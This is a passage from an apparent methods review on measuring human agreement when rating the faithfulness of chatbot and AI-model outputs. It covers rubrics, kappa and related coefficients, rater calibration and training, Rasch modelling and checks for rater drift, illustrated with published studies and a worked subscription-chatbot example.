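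The rubric has three scales from 0 to 3, with a description of each score and worked examples. For the displacement scale, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and score what is left. They give a 0 or 1 if the remaining text is a complete reply, a 2 if it is noticeably thin, and a 3 if almost nothing remains. This gives raters a specific procedure to follow instead of a vague question about whether the chatbot was too soothing.

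Two people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, scored the same 191 responses as the two authors. The table compares their weighted kappas with the authors'.

| Scale | Outside raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply advance the user's goal? | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Does it recognise practical constraints? | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Has comfort displaced help? | 0.79 | 0.82 |

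The outsiders agreed with each other about as well as the authors did, so the written guide seems to have conveyed most of what the authors meant. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, whereas Ariel and Laban count a response as displaced only if its average score is 2 or more. Raters still have to judge what counts as "noticeably thin", and on whether a response scored at least 2, the two outsiders' balanced accuracy against each other was 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5.

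The study doesn't measure faithfulness, since warm but useless advice can be accurate. The high kappas may also be partly due to responses that were easy to tell apart, because no raters worked without the anchors for comparison.

### One failed boundary can hide in a high kappa

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drafts legal answers. The study used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to score the answers' correctness from 1 to 5, and compared its scores on 120 answers with those of two legally trained annotators. Weighted kappa was 0.979 between the two annotators and 0.845 between the model and the annotators.

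The judge gave nine of the answers a 4, but both annotators gave them a 5. Qian and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the anchors. A 5 requires sound reasoning and correct citations, while a 4 allows "minor reasoning gaps or one weak citation". The rubric doesn't define "minor" or "weak", and the annotators may have ignored flaws that the judge counted.

Another possible explanation is that some of the nine answers may have been to yes/no questions, for which the rubric allowed only a 5 or a 1. If so, the judge's scores for those answers broke the rule, while the annotators' scores followed it. Qian and colleagues don't report question types for the nine answers, so we can't tell whether this happened.

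The overall kappa hid the problem for two reasons. The judge gave 99 of the 120 answers either a 1 or a 5, so most of the agreement came from telling clearly right answers from clearly wrong ones. The weighting also penalised confusing a 4 with a 5 only one-sixteenth as much as confusing a 1 with a 5.

The failed boundary between 4 and 5 did no harm here, because both scores counted as a pass. With a pass mark of 5, the judge would have failed nine answers that both annotators passed. A project should therefore check agreement at each boundary, especially the one that decides whether a text passes.

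The same annotators also checked 148 claims against their cited sources and labelled each one supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited, with a kappa of 0.846. On the 131 claims where they agreed, the system's automatic checker matched their exact label only 46% of the time. It flagged 88% of the claims they considered less than fully supported, but often chose a different label for the fault. Finer labels are therefore worth collecting only if their definitions separate them clearly.

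### What personnel research found about anchors

Faithfulness researchers have not directly compared the same scale with and without anchors, but personnel researchers have. Smith and Kendall introduced behaviourally anchored rating scales in 1963, with examples of conduct at work to illustrate points on the scale. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, 30 graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them. The study compared three formats:

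- performance dimensions derived by Smith and Kendall's approach, with behavioural anchors
- the same dimensions without the anchors
- dimensions that the researchers had chosen in advance

Ratings were too generous in all three formats. Some evidence suggested that the derived dimensions reduced this leniency and revealed more of the differences between the professors. But the first two formats shared those dimensions, so the anchors can't explain this benefit. Raters had only three professors to rate, so the study could also have missed a modest effect.

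A later review, *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, concludes from many comparisons that changing the scale had not been a particularly useful way to improve performance ratings. According to a set of slides by Gorman (2021), Landy and Farr reached a similar conclusion in 1980 and called for a moratorium on research into rating formats. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), researchers had already begun to turn away from the statistical properties of scales in the late 1970s.

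The case against anchors is weaker because much of this research used poor measures of success. Researchers often counted rating "errors", such as leniency or halo (letting a general impression affect every score). But if every professor being rated taught well, high scores for all of them would be correct. Gorman cites later work that makes this objection. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined and calculated these errors inconsistently.

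The results may also transfer poorly to faithfulness rating. A manager rates months of behaviour from memory, in conditions that the National Academies describe as difficult or impossible to standardise. A faithfulness rater has the source and the answer side by side and can check an anchor such as "one unfounded claim" directly. Anchors may therefore help more with faithfulness rating, but that needs testing.

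The best format can also depend on what the ratings are for. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports two experiments in which evaluative scales worked better for administrative decisions and descriptive scales for helping people improve. Similarly, a single faithfulness score may be enough to compare two chatbots, but a developer who wants to fix one needs to know which claims were wrong.

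### Who should write the criteria?

Writing a rubric takes time, so people may want a language model to do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,147 pairs of responses to users' instructions. People had already marked the better response in each pair, and language-model judges had to pick it. The judges worked with no rubric, a rubric they had generated themselves, or one written by people.

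For the human rubrics, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria from the instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The table shows how often three of the seven judges picked the better response.

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
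| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges improved by at least 22 percentage points with human rubrics instead of generated ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per item, so extra criteria from a model did not make up for a lack of good ones.

These results come from model judges choosing between responses, so they provide little evidence of how much a human-written rubric would help human raters check faithfulness. The researchers also selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. This is why some scores without a rubric fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Since people wrote both the rubrics and the correct answers, some of the gain may come from shared human preferences.

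The remaining errors show that even good criteria need a rule for combining them. One instruction required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. A judge noted that both responses failed the first requirement, then chose the one that satisfied more of the other criteria. Human raters without a rule could do the same. In the subscription rubric, one unfounded claim limits the score to 2, however many other claims are supported.

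### When a rubric is too narrow

A rubric can also raise agreement by replacing the original question with an easier one. If the only criterion for the subscription replies were "Does every number in the reply appear on the help page?", raters would rarely disagree and kappa would be close to 1. But they would reject "£144 a year" even though it follows from the page, and accept "You get a full refund if you cancel" even though the chatbot made it up. The labels would no longer measure faithfulness.

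Qian and colleagues use an automatic check that shows the same trade-off. An answer passes if it has at least one citation and every citation refers to a passage that the system retrieved. A program can apply this rule identically every time, but a retrieved passage may not support the claim attached to it, so Qian and colleagues check support in a separate audit. Similarly, a team that wanted a higher alpha on the PDSQI-9 could keep the question about citations and drop the one about accuracy, but it would lose the information that matters most to patients.

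Criteria that are too specific can reverse a verdict. One instruction in *RubricBench* asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the response to state that this was impossible and to handle a stated subset of cases. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and treated "all the cases" as a condition to meet. Using the generated rubric, the judge rejected an honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

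The subscription rubric also ignores omissions and the severity of errors. A reply whose only fault is the claim about VAT scores 2, and so does one whose only fault is the invented refund, although the second could cost a customer money. If the help page added that cancellation takes effect only after three months, a reply could leave this out and still score 5, as long as the page supported every claim it made.

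Organisers could add a severity scale and a question about misleading omissions, but raters would probably agree less on these than on a count of claims. That lower agreement would be acceptable if the labels are meant to protect customers. A free-text box for problems the rubric doesn't cover adds little work and helps the organisers see what they have left out.

### Rating or ranking

Some of these difficulties come from asking for a score at all. In best-worst scaling, raters instead see several texts and pick the best and the worst. With four texts, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods for judging the strength of sentiment in language and found best-worst scaling significantly more reliable for the same number of annotations.

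Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tried both methods on faithfulness in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021). Crowd workers judged four models' summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets, with three workers per summary. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers rated the gap between the best and worst summaries from 1 to 3.

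They measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement on the systems by splitting the ratings into two halves and correlating the results.

| Dataset and method | Alpha, individual summaries | Correlation, systems |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| CNN/DailyMail, best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
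| CNN/DailyMail, best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| XSum, five-point scale | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum, ten-point scale | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| XSum, best-worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| XSum, best-worst with gap | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where workers gave many summaries a 4 or 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that ranking forced workers to separate summaries they would otherwise have scored alike. On XSum, whose summaries varied more in quality, the simple methods performed about equally well. The correlations are based on only four systems, so small differences between correlations mean little.

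The ten-point scale was more reliable than the five-point scale on both datasets, so fewer options don't always make ratings more reliable, even though the yes/no question had better agreement in Shin's study. But alpha for individual summaries never rose above 0.31, so none of the four methods produced individual labels that a project could trust.

Workers also agreed more often when they ranked. On CNN/DailyMail, all three workers gave the same answer for 25% of summaries with best-worst scaling, compared with 12% on the five-point scale. Much of this gap arises because ranking allows only three answers (best, worst or neither) instead of five. Workers choosing at random would all have agreed on about 16% of summaries with best-worst scaling and 4% on the five-point scale.

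A week later, 43 of the workers repeated 860 annotations, and their scores on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. Tang and colleagues don't report a matching figure for ranking, so we don't know whether people are more consistent with themselves when they rank.

Ranking could recover a distinction that the subscription rubric loses. If raters compared the two replies that scored 2, they would probably rank the invented refund below the claim about VAT. But they might prefer a reply because it reads better, so they would still need instructions about what "more faithful" means.

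A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best text is faithful. If four chatbots each invent a different refund policy, a rater must still rank one reply as the most faithful. A ranking may be enough to choose between chatbots, but a detector that accepts or rejects single replies needs labels for the claims in them.

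## Training raters and checking them over time

A rubric can't cover every reply. Suppose the chatbot tells the subscription customer, "You can cancel at any time without a fee." The help page allows customers to cancel at any time but doesn't mention fees. One rater labels the claim altered, because the page covers cancellation and the claim goes further than the page does. Another labels it unfounded, because the absence of a fee is a new fact, like the invented refund in the borderline examples. If the page supports the rest, the first rater gives the reply a 4 and the second a 2.

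Both raters have followed the written rule, so rereading it won't help. They need calibration to discover that they disagree, settle the case and practise applying the answer to new replies. The organisers then have to check whether the raters still apply the same rule months later.

### From the first pilot to the main work

Two reports describe the early steps. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work, and includes a workflow for getting consistent labels from experts. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that advise simulated investors on funds. One of its scales measures whether a simulated investor's statements fit the account data, which is close to source faithfulness with that data as the source. In one example, the investor claims to have sold everything while 88%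 of the account is still invested.

With scheduled checks added, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draft the guideline and look for gaps before any rater sees it.
2. Run a pilot in which every rater labels the same items alone.
3. Review the disagreements and revise the guideline.
4. Run a second pilot on new items, and repeat if raters still disagree.
5. Start the main work, giving some of the items to more than one rater.
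6. Check each rater at fixed intervals.

Draft guidelines often have gaps. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one of eight kinds of weakness in 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines they examined. The weaknesses included ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and missing rules for edge cases.

For the pilot, Chen and colleagues recommend a varied batch with many edge cases, since easy items would hide later disagreements between raters. Raters label the batch independently before discussing it, so the organisers can see each person's own judgement. If two raters still can't agree after the discussion, a neutral expert decides, which prevents either rater from prevailing just by persisting.

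In the subscription project, the organisers might settle the dispute over fees with a new rule: "If a claim adds a fact that the page doesn't mention, label it unfounded, even if the page covers the same topic." The second pilot should then use different claims, such as "Support answers most emails within one working day, in any language." Raters who have learned the rule will label this unfounded, while those who only memorised the answer about fees may not.

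Checking raters on new items also helps distinguish calibration from adjudication. Agreement rises when raters revise their scores for the same texts, as SummEval's experts did, but this doesn't show that they will agree on the next batch.

Even with new items, organisers can mistake an easier batch for better raters. Suppose two raters agree on 95% of ordinary replies and 60% of borderline ones, and training changes neither figure. If half the pilot items are borderline but only a tenth of the items in the main work are, overall agreement will rise from about 78% to about 92% even though the raters haven't improved.

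Gong and colleagues repeated their pilot until agreement was stable. This is sensible, but raters can pass a small pilot by luck. Suppose two raters who use "faithful" and "unfaithful" equally often have a true kappa of 0.6, never improve, and stop once their measured kappa reaches 0.7 on a batch of 30 items. They have about a 26% chance of passing in any one round and a 59% chance within three. The kappa from the passing round is therefore likely to be too high, and the organisers should report agreement from the main labelling work instead.

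Gong and colleagues did this for their two main annotators before experts settled the disagreements. They also asked two people who had not helped develop the guideline to label a random sample.

| What the annotators scored | Main annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Do the investor's statements fit the data? | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Does the investor seem realistic? | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Does the advice comply with the rules? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
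| Is the advice accurate? | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Is the advice personalised? | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The main annotators' figures are weighted kappas, but Gong and colleagues don't name the coefficient for the new annotators, whose sample for the first two scales was only 30 conversations, so the comparison is rough. On four scales, the new annotators agreed about as well as the main annotators or better, which suggests that the written guideline conveyed most of what raters needed. On personalisation they agreed less, perhaps because the main annotators had developed a shared understanding that the guideline didn't include.

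We can't tell from these figures how much calibration helped, because there is no matching figure from the first pilot. Chen and colleagues call their workflow effective in practice, but that describes the workflow as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration round.

### Training raters to a common standard

Personnel psychologists have studied a similar method, frame-of-reference training, for decades. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because warning raters about errors such as leniency had produced inconsistent results. Trainers instead give raters a standard for each quality they will judge, so that everyone has the same idea of good and bad performance. Raters typically practise on examples and learn how their scores compare with the intended ones.

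There is good evidence that this training works for judging people's performance. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt with more than four times as many studies, and concluded that the training improves rating accuracy. In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to target scores set by experts, and raters who move towards the same target will also tend to agree more with one another.

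But raters may come close to the target just because the trainers taught them that target. If the organisers of the subscription project mistakenly taught raters to ignore the missing word "most", training would bring the labels closer to the target but further from the rubric. Practice may also account for some of the benefit, since people often improve at a task when they repeat it and get feedback.

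In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to rate trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on how the tools performed. The trial was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but because it had an untrained comparison group, it is more informative than a high kappa from a team in which everyone was trained.

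Faithfulness may suit this kind of training better than surgical skill does, because trainers can justify a label by pointing to a passage. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) trained nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth to score how closely a model's conclusion matched the published conclusion of a medical review. The raters first worked through examples that showed the correct score and highlighted the reasons for it. All nine had this training, so the study can't show how much it improved their scores.

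Explanations matter because a label alone leaves raters to guess the rule behind it. A rater told only that "without a fee" is unfounded might conclude that every claim about money needs its own sentence on the page, and then reject "£144 a year". Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, consider explanations particularly important for giving annotators a shared understanding of a task. They used reconstructed reasoning to write clearer guidelines, and found that language models following those guidelines agreed with one another more. They suggest that human raters might benefit too, but did not test this.

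### Trained psychiatrists who still disagreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found poor agreement between raters despite using subject experts, anchored scales and initial calibration. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each reply on eight qualities, using five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

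The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, where they reviewed the scales, discussed the anchors, rated practice examples and talked through their differences. They then rated all 360 replies independently. The table shows five of the eight qualities.

| Quality | ICC, single rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
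| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

The single-rater ICCs for all eight qualities were below 0.40, which is poor under the guideline that Jafari and colleagues used. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability, but no quality reached 0.60, the guideline's threshold for "good".

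The raters disagreed most about whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews afterwards showed that Rater C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

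Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but held different professional principles. One put avoiding harm first, another wanted replies that would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have resolved the disagreement, because there may be no correct answer to find and prolonged discussion could make experts conform to a group view instead of giving their own.

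The interviews support this account, but a clearer rule could still have removed some of the disagreement. The organisers could have capped the boundaries score at 2 for any reply that doesn't identify itself as coming from an AI. Rater A could have followed that rule without believing in it, just as a faithfulness rater can ignore outside knowledge when asked to. The psychiatrists would then have agreed more often, although the rule wouldn't show whose principle was better. The organisers would have chosen between those principles themselves and should say so when they publish the labels.

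Jafari and colleagues also take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that some raters scored high when others scored low. A consistent difference in severity can produce the same result. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another. Rater C's near-constant score suggests that much of the negative value came from a difference in severity.

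The study also describes the harm scales inconsistently. The methods section defines 5 as the best score on every quality, but the results treat higher scores as more harm. Rater C's averages for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three raters. Jafari and colleagues take these scores as evidence that Rater C had a coherent view of the replies as both inadequate and dangerous. But if 5 meant the least harm, Rater C considered the replies nearly harmless, and that part of the argument fails.

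One 90-minute calibration session was not enough to get this panel of psychiatrists to agree closely. They might have agreed even less without it, but the study had no uncalibrated ratings for comparison. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistently they applied their own standards.

Faithfulness raters can check their judgements against the source, which gives them an advantage over these psychiatrists, one of whom said there is "no blood test for a good response". If one rater says the help page doesn't mention VAT, another can disprove it by finding the sentence that does. Raters can also use the source to settle many disputes without anyone having to give up a principle. This may help explain why the calibrated medical experts in PERCS agreed almost perfectly on errors in summaries.

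However, raters can't tell from the source how strictly to read it. One careful rater may accept anything a reasonable customer would infer from the help page, while another accepts only what its sentences entail. Both can defend their approach and apply it for months. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start. A faithfulness project could likewise ask each rater to write down what counts as implied support, then compare the answers before the first pilot.

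### Separating strict raters from poor replies

If one rater passes 60% of replies and another passes 40%, the second may be stricter or may have received worse replies. Comparing pass rates is fair only if the raters labelled the same replies or were assigned replies at random. Large examination programmes face the same problem when different examiners mark different scripts.

The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical method for separating these effects. In its simplest form, for a pass-or-fail label, it is:

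ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the reply − severity of the rater

P is the probability that the rater passes the reply. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, so a reply whose quality equals the rater's severity has a 50% chance of passing. The next table shows P for two replies and two raters.

| | Lenient rater (severity 0) | Strict rater (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply (quality 1.5) | 82% | 62% |
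| Worse reply (quality −0.5) | 38% | 18% |

The strict rater is less likely than the lenient rater to pass either reply. But if the strict rater saw only replies like the better one and the lenient rater saw only replies like the worse one, the strict rater would pass 62% and the lenient rater 38%. Comparing those rates directly would make the strict rater look more lenient.

For a five-point scale, the model adds a term for how hard it is to reach each score:

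ln(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty of step k

Software estimates all the terms together from the ratings, which works only if raters are linked, either by replies they both labelled or through other raters. If A and B both label some replies, and B and C both label others, the software can compare A with C through B. If nothing links two groups of raters, lower scores from one group could reflect stricter raters or worse replies, and the software can't separate the two effects.

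The comparison through B also assumes that B was equally strict with both sets of replies. In the eleven-rater study, only Raters H and L connected the Korean and English groups, and their average scores moved in opposite directions between the two. A model that gave each of them a single severity would therefore be unreliable for comparing the groups.

A severity estimate can correct for a rater who is consistently harsh, but not for one who is judging something else. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.901 for one psychiatrist, Rater B, and 0.051 for another, Rater C. Subtracting a constant from Rater C's scores wouldn't make the two psychiatrists' ideas of those qualities match. Similarly, a single severity estimate can't describe a faithfulness rater who is strict about numbers and lenient about dates. Organisers can look for this by checking whether the rater's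 labels differ from the model's predictions more often for one kind of claim.

### Checking whether a rater's standard has moved

Rater drift is a change over time in how severely one person rates or how they use the scale. A rater who finds few invented claims in the first month may start to expect none and read less carefully. Another may notice a new kind of error and become stricter about it. Even when a change is an improvement, the project ends up with labels made to two different standards.

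Organisers can check for drift by mixing some replies from the first week into later batches and comparing the new labels with the original ones. A rater's rejection rate isn't enough on its own. If the company updates its chatbot in week four and the rate falls from 30% to 20%, the replies may have improved or the rater may have become more lenient. The Rasch model can estimate a separate severity for each rater in each week, but if every rater becomes more lenient at the same rate, the result will look like an improvement in the replies.

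Organisers can also measure intra-rater agreement by giving raters some replies twice, which helps explain why raters disagree with each other. If two raters each repeat their own labels 95% of the time but match each other only 70% of the time, they are probably applying different rules, which the organisers should compare. If each repeats only 70% of their own labels, the question may be unclear or the raters careless, and agreeing on one rule may not help much.

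Raters are normally somewhat inconsistent even when the standard hasn't changed. When Tang and colleagues' crowd workers repeated the task, their scores changed by 0.92 points on average. If they had picked randomly from the five scores both times, with equal probability, the average change would have been 1.6 points. The workers were more consistent than chance, but a change of nearly one point could turn a 3 into a 4 and alter whether a summary passes.

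Organisers need to know the direction of each score change to detect drift, because the average size of the changes doesn't reveal it. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average change is one point, but the rater is no stricter or more lenient overall. If nearly all the scores fall, the rater's standard has probably moved. Ideally, organisers also run two retests, one after about a week to estimate ordinary inconsistency and another after three months to see whether labels have changed more than that.

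Memory can make a rater seem more consistent than they are. Suppose a rater would repeat 80% of their labels if they judged every reply afresh, but remembers 30% of the replies and copies the earlier label. The labels will match on 86% of replies (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80). If the rater uses both labels equally often, kappa will rise from 0.60 to 0.72 without any improvement in judgement.

A longer gap between the two ratings reduces this effect but leaves more time for drift. Organisers can also avoid striking items, since a rater is more likely to remember an invented £500 refund than a missing "most". Changing the names or prices in a reply makes it harder to recognise, but may also change how hard it is to judge.

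### Using reference items

Organisers can check raters with reference items, whose labels they have already agreed. These measure whether a rater still applies the project's rules. A retest, which compares a rater's old and new labels, measures only whether the rater is consistent, so someone who wrongly accepts "without a fee" in both January and June would score perfectly.

Reference items can be open or hidden. With open ones, like the marked examples in Ha and colleagues' study, raters know they are being trained and can learn from the explanation. Hidden ones look like ordinary work, so they give a better idea of how carefully a rater normally reads. An item is no longer a good hidden test for a rater who has seen its answer, because a correct label may come from memory, so a project needs separate sets for teaching and checking. Raters should know from the start that there will be hidden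 checks, even if they don't know which items are used.

When a check uses few reference items, a rater's measured accuracy can change a lot by chance. Suppose a rater labels 18 of 20 items correctly in January and 14 of 20 in June, a fall from 90% to 70%. The table shows how often a difference at least this large would occur by chance if the rater's true accuracy hadn't changed. The calculation uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and assumes that the items are different each time but equally difficult.

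| Correct in January | Correct in June | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 24% |
| 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 3% |
| 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 | 0.3% |

These percentages are weak evidence of drift when each check has 20 items, but strong evidence when each has 80. The middle row shows that a long first check makes a later check of only 20 items more informative.

The true size of the drop is also uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point improvement to a 44-point decline with 20 items, and from an 8-point to a 32-point decline with 80. A score of 14 out of 20 therefore justifies promptly giving the rater more reference items, but not discarding months of work.

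The kind of mistake can matter more than the number. Suppose the June set contained ten faithful and ten unfaithful replies, and all six mistakes were unfaithful replies that the rater had accepted. If mistakes were equally likely on every item, all six would fall on the same type of reply only about 1% of the time. The pattern suggests that the rater is too lenient, and comparing it with the two mistakes from January would help to show whether the leniency is new. Six mistakes spread across both types would suggest tiredness or carelessness.

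Organisers should also compare the rater with colleagues who labelled the same reference items. If everyone's score fell in June, that month's items may have been harder, or their agreed labels may contain errors. In a project with many raters, some will seem to drift by chance. A rule that wrongly flags a stable rater in 5% of checks will produce about three false alarms in six weekly checks of ten stable raters.

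If further items confirm the drift, retraining the rater fixes only future labels, so the organisers also need to find out when the change began and have someone re-label a sample of the work done since the rater last passed a check. This is easier if they check raters every few weeks and record the date of every label and every change to the guideline. A rater who appears stricter from 1 May might have started following a rule that took effect that day.

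### Agreement through group pressure

Raters who meet every month to calibrate can learn to agree with the group instead of reading the source. Suppose the most senior rater in the subscription project believes that leaving out "most" doesn't matter and persuades two colleagues. In the next pilot, all three accept "Support replies within a working day." Their kappa rises, but their labels have become less accurate, because that claim counts as altered under the rubric.

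Chen and colleagues recommend independent labelling and a neutral expert for deadlocks, which would reduce the risk. Organisers can also record who changes their mind in discussions. If two junior raters make nearly all the changes, they may be learning from a more careful colleague or giving in to a more confident one. If they are learning, they can usually cite a passage they had missed.

Hidden reference items would expose the mistake about "most" if people outside the meetings had agreed on the items' labels. If the senior rater had written those labels, the whole team would score 100% despite the mistake. Bringing in a newcomer occasionally is another check, like the two extra annotators in Gong and colleagues' study. If the newcomer follows the written guideline and keeps labelling the claim "altered", the organisers should recheck the help page before retraining the newcomer.

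## Reading an agreement figure

A project that has trained and checked its raters usually publishes one number for how well they agree. That number can make stable labels look unstable, or the reverse, because it also depends on how common each label is, how much the texts differ, how many people's ratings the researchers averaged, and whether the raters had already talked to each other.

### When nearly every text is faithful

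Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot replies, and nearly all of the replies are good.

| | Rater B: faithful | Rater B: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: faithful | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| Rater A: unfaithful | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The raters match on 94 replies. In the first worked example, where each rater called half the items faithful, 94 matches gave a kappa of 0.88. Here each rater says "faithful" 97 times, so two people labelling at random at those rates would match on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418 of the replies. That leaves:

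kappa = (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ −0.03

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, because raters who nearly always match score slightly worse than chance. Whether the low figure is misleading depends on what the labels are for. If the company wants to know what share of its replies are faithful, both raters give the same answer, 97%. If it wants to train a detector, the labels are close to useless, because each rater flagged three replies, with none in common. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, which is easy to miss in the 94% agreement figure.

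But kappa also depends on very few replies here. In the next table, raw agreement stays at 94% and only the number of replies that both raters reject changes.

| Replies both raters reject | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.37 |

Even if the two raters would both reject 3% of replies in the long run, a batch of 100 would contain no such reply about 5% of the time. If they disagreed as often as they did in this batch, their long-run kappa would be about 0.47, so this batch's result of −0.03 can't rule out moderate agreement. The organisers need more unfaithful replies, either from a larger batch or by adding some they expect to be bad. If they add some, the new kappa will measure agreement on the enriched batch, not on the replies customers normally get.

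Hussain and Nielbo (2026) encountered this problem with real faithfulness ratings in *The Coverage Illusion*, a study of a system that answers readers' questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three people scored 100 of the system's responses from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

| Quality | Mean score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
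| Quality of the retrieved articles | 4.21 | 0.60 |

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the 0.01 to scores clustering at the top of the scale, and say that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha near 0 if nearly every item received the same rating. The clustering explanation is plausible, but perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha of 1 as long as their ratings varied at all, because alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

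Suppose two raters each give 90 answers a 5 and ten answers a 4. If they give the 4s to the same ten answers, alpha is 1. If only one answer gets a 4 from both raters, alpha is close to 0. The mean is 4.9 in both cases. Alpha can therefore be high when most scores are high, but it depends on the few lower scores. The Danish ratings are good evidence that the system rarely strays from its sources, but much weaker evidence about which answers stray.

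### Gwet's AC1 and its critics

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that stays high when one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, the formula in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reduces to 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters called faithful. For the 100 replies, that is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582:

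AC1 = (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) ≈ 0.94

When the labels are evenly split, AC1's chance term is at its maximum of 0.5, and AC1 equals the kappa of 0.88. As the labels become more lopsided, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VABench*, report both coefficients for the same judgements. Their benchmark tests AI models that control simulated robots. Three annotators reviewed 3,360 attempts and answered up to nine yes/no questions about each. These are three of the nine:

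| Question | All three agreed | Majority said yes | Fleiss's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model locate the right object? | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.723 | 0.982 |
| Did it choose movements that suit the task? | 99.9% | 98.8% | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Did it analyse the contact closely beforehand? | 87.4% | 32.1% | 0.797 | 0.856 |

Of the nine questions, the one about locating the object has the lowest kappa, while the one about analysing the contact has the lowest AC1. Zhang and colleagues say that kappa understates agreement when labels are skewed, and they interpret the two coefficients together.

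But skew alone can't explain the kappa of 0.723, because the question about movements was even more skewed and had a kappa of 0.968. The published figures imply that on the movements question, all three annotators said "no" to about 40 attempts and split on only four. On locating the object, they all said "no" to about 75 attempts and split on 87. The annotators often disagreed about whether the model had failed to find the object, and the AC1 of 0.982 doesn't show this.

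*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who found that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa and who recommend it for small, skewed samples. It also reports the main objection to AC1, that it changes the underlying model of chance instead of repairing kappa. Nobody can observe chance agreement directly, so each coefficient assumes how raters would have labelled the items without any real agreement.

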